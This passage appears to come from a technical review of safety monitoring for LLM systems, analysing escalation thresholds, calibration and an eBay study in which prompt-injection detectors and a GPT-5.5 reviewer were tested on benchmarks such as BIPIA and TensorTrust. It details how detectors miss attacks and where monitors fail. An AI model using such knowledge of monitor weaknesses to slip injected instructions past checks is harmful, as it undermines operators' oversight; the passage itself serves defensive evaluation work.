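Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right about 90% of escalated cases, rather than having clinicians review them, and calculated how low that figure could fall before each policy failed. The limit was 69% for the agent based on Claude Opus 5 and 89% for the one based on GPT-5.6-Luna, so a reviewer only slightly worse than assumed would make the GPT-5.6-Luna policy fail. An operator who hasn't yet measured the reviewer's accuracy can report the same kind of limit and later check whether the reviewer meets it.

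A statistical test can replace a fixed margin. Pona and colleagues used one to choose thresholds for a system that had to be at least 80% accurate. They ordered the candidate thresholds by their error on one set of data. They then tested each in turn on a second set, against the hypothesis that its true error was above 20%, and stopped at the first that failed. Of the thresholds that passed, they chose the one with the fewest escalations.

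| Over 500 random splits | Observed error only | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Splits where the chosen policy missed the target | 43.6% | 5.6% |
| Splits where the method found a policy | 99.2% | 66.0% |
| Average escalation rate of the policies found | 20.8% | 45.2% |

The test more than doubled the number of reviews, and in a third of the splits it found no acceptable threshold. Escalating fewer cases would have appeared to save reviews on the data used to choose the threshold, but it would have missed the target almost half the time.

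Conformal thresholds still need a margin because they limit the miss rate only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The threshold from one particular set can still produce a miss rate above the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter guarantee that the chosen threshold meets the limit with high probability. The stricter guarantee needs a more cautious threshold and usually more calibration data.

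Before the test, the team has to freeze everything that can change a decision, including the reviewer's model, prompt and threshold. If it rewrites the prompt or changes a threshold afterwards, it needs a new test set.

### A test on 47,611 prompts

Lan and colleagues at eBay ran one of the largest tests of a guard and reviewer together. They compared three prompt-injection detectors: the 22-million and 86-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and the commercial model Jev. GPT-5.5 was the reviewer and stated a probability of attack for each prompt. The researchers scaled the probabilities from Prompt Guard and GPT-5.5 using the separate calibration sets described earlier, but left Jev's unchanged.

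The test set combined four benchmarks. The last two columns show how temperature scaling changed the calibration of the larger Prompt Guard.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Harmless | ECE, raw → scaled | NLL, raw → scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions hidden in outside content) | 36,075 | 53 | 0.984 → 0.713 | 6.157 → 1.262 |
| PIDS-Bench (disguised attacks and harmless lookalikes) | 5,380 | 5,488 | 0.319 → 0.118 | 1.673 → 0.616 |
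| TensorTrust (attacks written by players of a game) | 526 | 0 | 0.179 → 0.342 | 0.886 → 0.463 |
| NotInject (harmless prompts with suspicious words) | 0 | 89 | 0.070 → 0.295 | 0.257 → 0.366 |

Attacks made up 88.2% of the test set, and most of them came from BIPIA, so the pooled results mainly describe that benchmark.

| Detector | AUROC | Missed at 0.5 | False alarms at 0.5 | ECE | Brier | NLL |
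|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, raw | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.064 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, scaled | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.104 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, raw | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.801 | 0.794 | 4.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, scaled | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.607 | 0.495 | 1.259 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.432 |
| GPT-5.5, raw | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.664 |
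| GPT-5.5, scaled | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.550 |

Temperature scaling cut the larger Prompt Guard's NLL by almost four-fifths but recovered none of the 39,119 attacks it had missed at a threshold of 0.5. It only raised their average predicted probability of attack from 0.01 to 0.29. At that threshold, both sizes of Prompt Guard flagged a larger share of harmless prompts than of attacks. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but the benefit is limited by how well the model ranks attacks above harmless prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the larger model caught 1.2% of attacks and Jev caught 12.5%. Heimann and colleagues also found the larger Prompt Guard weak on contracts, where it caught 21% to 24% of planted instructions at the same false-alarm rate.

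The scaled probabilities were still poor compared with constant predictions, a comparison that isn't in the study but follows from its published counts. Assigning every prompt a probability of 0.882, the share of attacks in the test set, would give an NLL of 0.36 and a Brier score of 0.10. No detector came close to those scores, although this constant has an unfair advantage because it comes from the test set. A constant of 0.5 requires no knowledge of the test set, and its NLL of 0.69 and Brier score of 0.25 still beat Jev and both scaled versions of Prompt Guard.

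The second constant also shows that the fitted temperature was too low for the test set. As T grows, every probability approaches 0.5 and the NLL approaches 0.69, but the scaled Prompt Guard had an NLL of 1.10. This suggests that Prompt Guard made fewer confident mistakes on the calibration data. Temperature scaling also has no intercept to raise the probabilities on a set of mostly attacks.

### What the reviewer added

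Lan and colleagues then sent each detector's least certain prompts to GPT-5.5, escalating more until the final miss rate fell to 1%. The costs are again 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. The last row gives the cost of blocking every prompt and isn't from the study.

| Policy | Escalated | Final miss rate | Final false-alarm rate | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M and reviewer | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.55% | 1.387 |
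| Prompt Guard 2 22M and reviewer | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.69% | 1.394 |
| Jev and reviewer | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.84% | 1.349 |
| Block everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.118 |

Blocking every prompt costs less than a tenth as much as any of the tested systems. Because so few prompts are harmless, blocking all of them costs 0.118 per item. In the tested systems, reviews cost about 0.46 per item and the remaining misses cost more than 0.8.

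The reviewer's threshold explains much of this. Lan and colleagues set it at a scaled probability of 0.0527 to avoid misses. On its calibration set, the reviewer missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless prompts. Before scaling with a temperature of 1.591, this threshold corresponds to a stated probability of 0.01, so GPT-5.5 blocked almost any prompt it gave even a 1% chance of being an attack.

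With those error rates, escalation is never better than blocking at the study's costs. A review spares at most 1.4% of harmless prompts, so it saves at most 0.014 per item but costs 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless prompts, and the formula for imperfect reviewers would give an escalation band from 0.8% to 2.1%.

The test results are consistent with the reviewer blocking nearly every prompt it received. With the larger Prompt Guard, the detector decided about 3,860 prompts without the reviewer, and the whole system allowed about 3,770. The numbers were about 3,595 and 3,590 for the smaller Prompt Guard, and about 3,545 and 3,445 for Jev. These totals don't prove that the reviewer blocked almost everything, because they would also be possible if it allowed some prompts and the detector blocked a similar number alone. But if it did, blocking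 those prompts automatically would have given nearly the same error rates without the cost and the delay of almost four seconds.

### How far the results carry over

The 92% escalation rate depends heavily on the artificial prevalence of attacks, which make up 87% of the prompts. If the detector blocks few prompts on its own, it has to escalate nearly all of these attacks to the reviewer for the system to miss at most 1% of them, however well it ranks prompts.

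At a prevalence of 1%, the comparison with blocking everything reverses, and the system would have the lower cost. If the larger Prompt Guard and its reviewer kept their final error rates, and the reviewer blocked everything it saw, the system would escalate about 41% of traffic at a cost of 0.62 per item, compared with 0.99 for blocking everything and 1.00 for allowing everything. Blocking the escalated prompts automatically would reduce the cost to 0.41. These figures assume that live attacks and harmless prompts resemble those in the benchmarks. That is doubtful for the harmless prompts, since nearly all the harmless test prompts come from a benchmark designed to provoke false alarms.

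Lan and colleagues report no confidence intervals and warn against drawing conclusions from the small differences between detectors. If all the attacks were independent, the 95% interval for a miss rate of 0.998% would run from 0.9% to 1.1%. If they came in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, it would run from 0.7% to 1.3%. Prompt Guard's escalation rate of 91.89%, compared with 92.55% for Jev, is therefore not enough evidence that it needs fewer reviews. An operator also couldn't have chosen these rates in advance, because they are the points at which the test results first met the target. A policy fixed before the test would have needed a margin, and so probably even more escalation.

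The study tested only one reviewer at one threshold, so its results can't distinguish a detector that escalates the wrong prompts from a reviewer that blocks too many correctly escalated ones. Rerunning the test with GPT-5.5's threshold at several values between 0.01 and 0.5, chosen on the reviewer's calibration set, would distinguish these cases.
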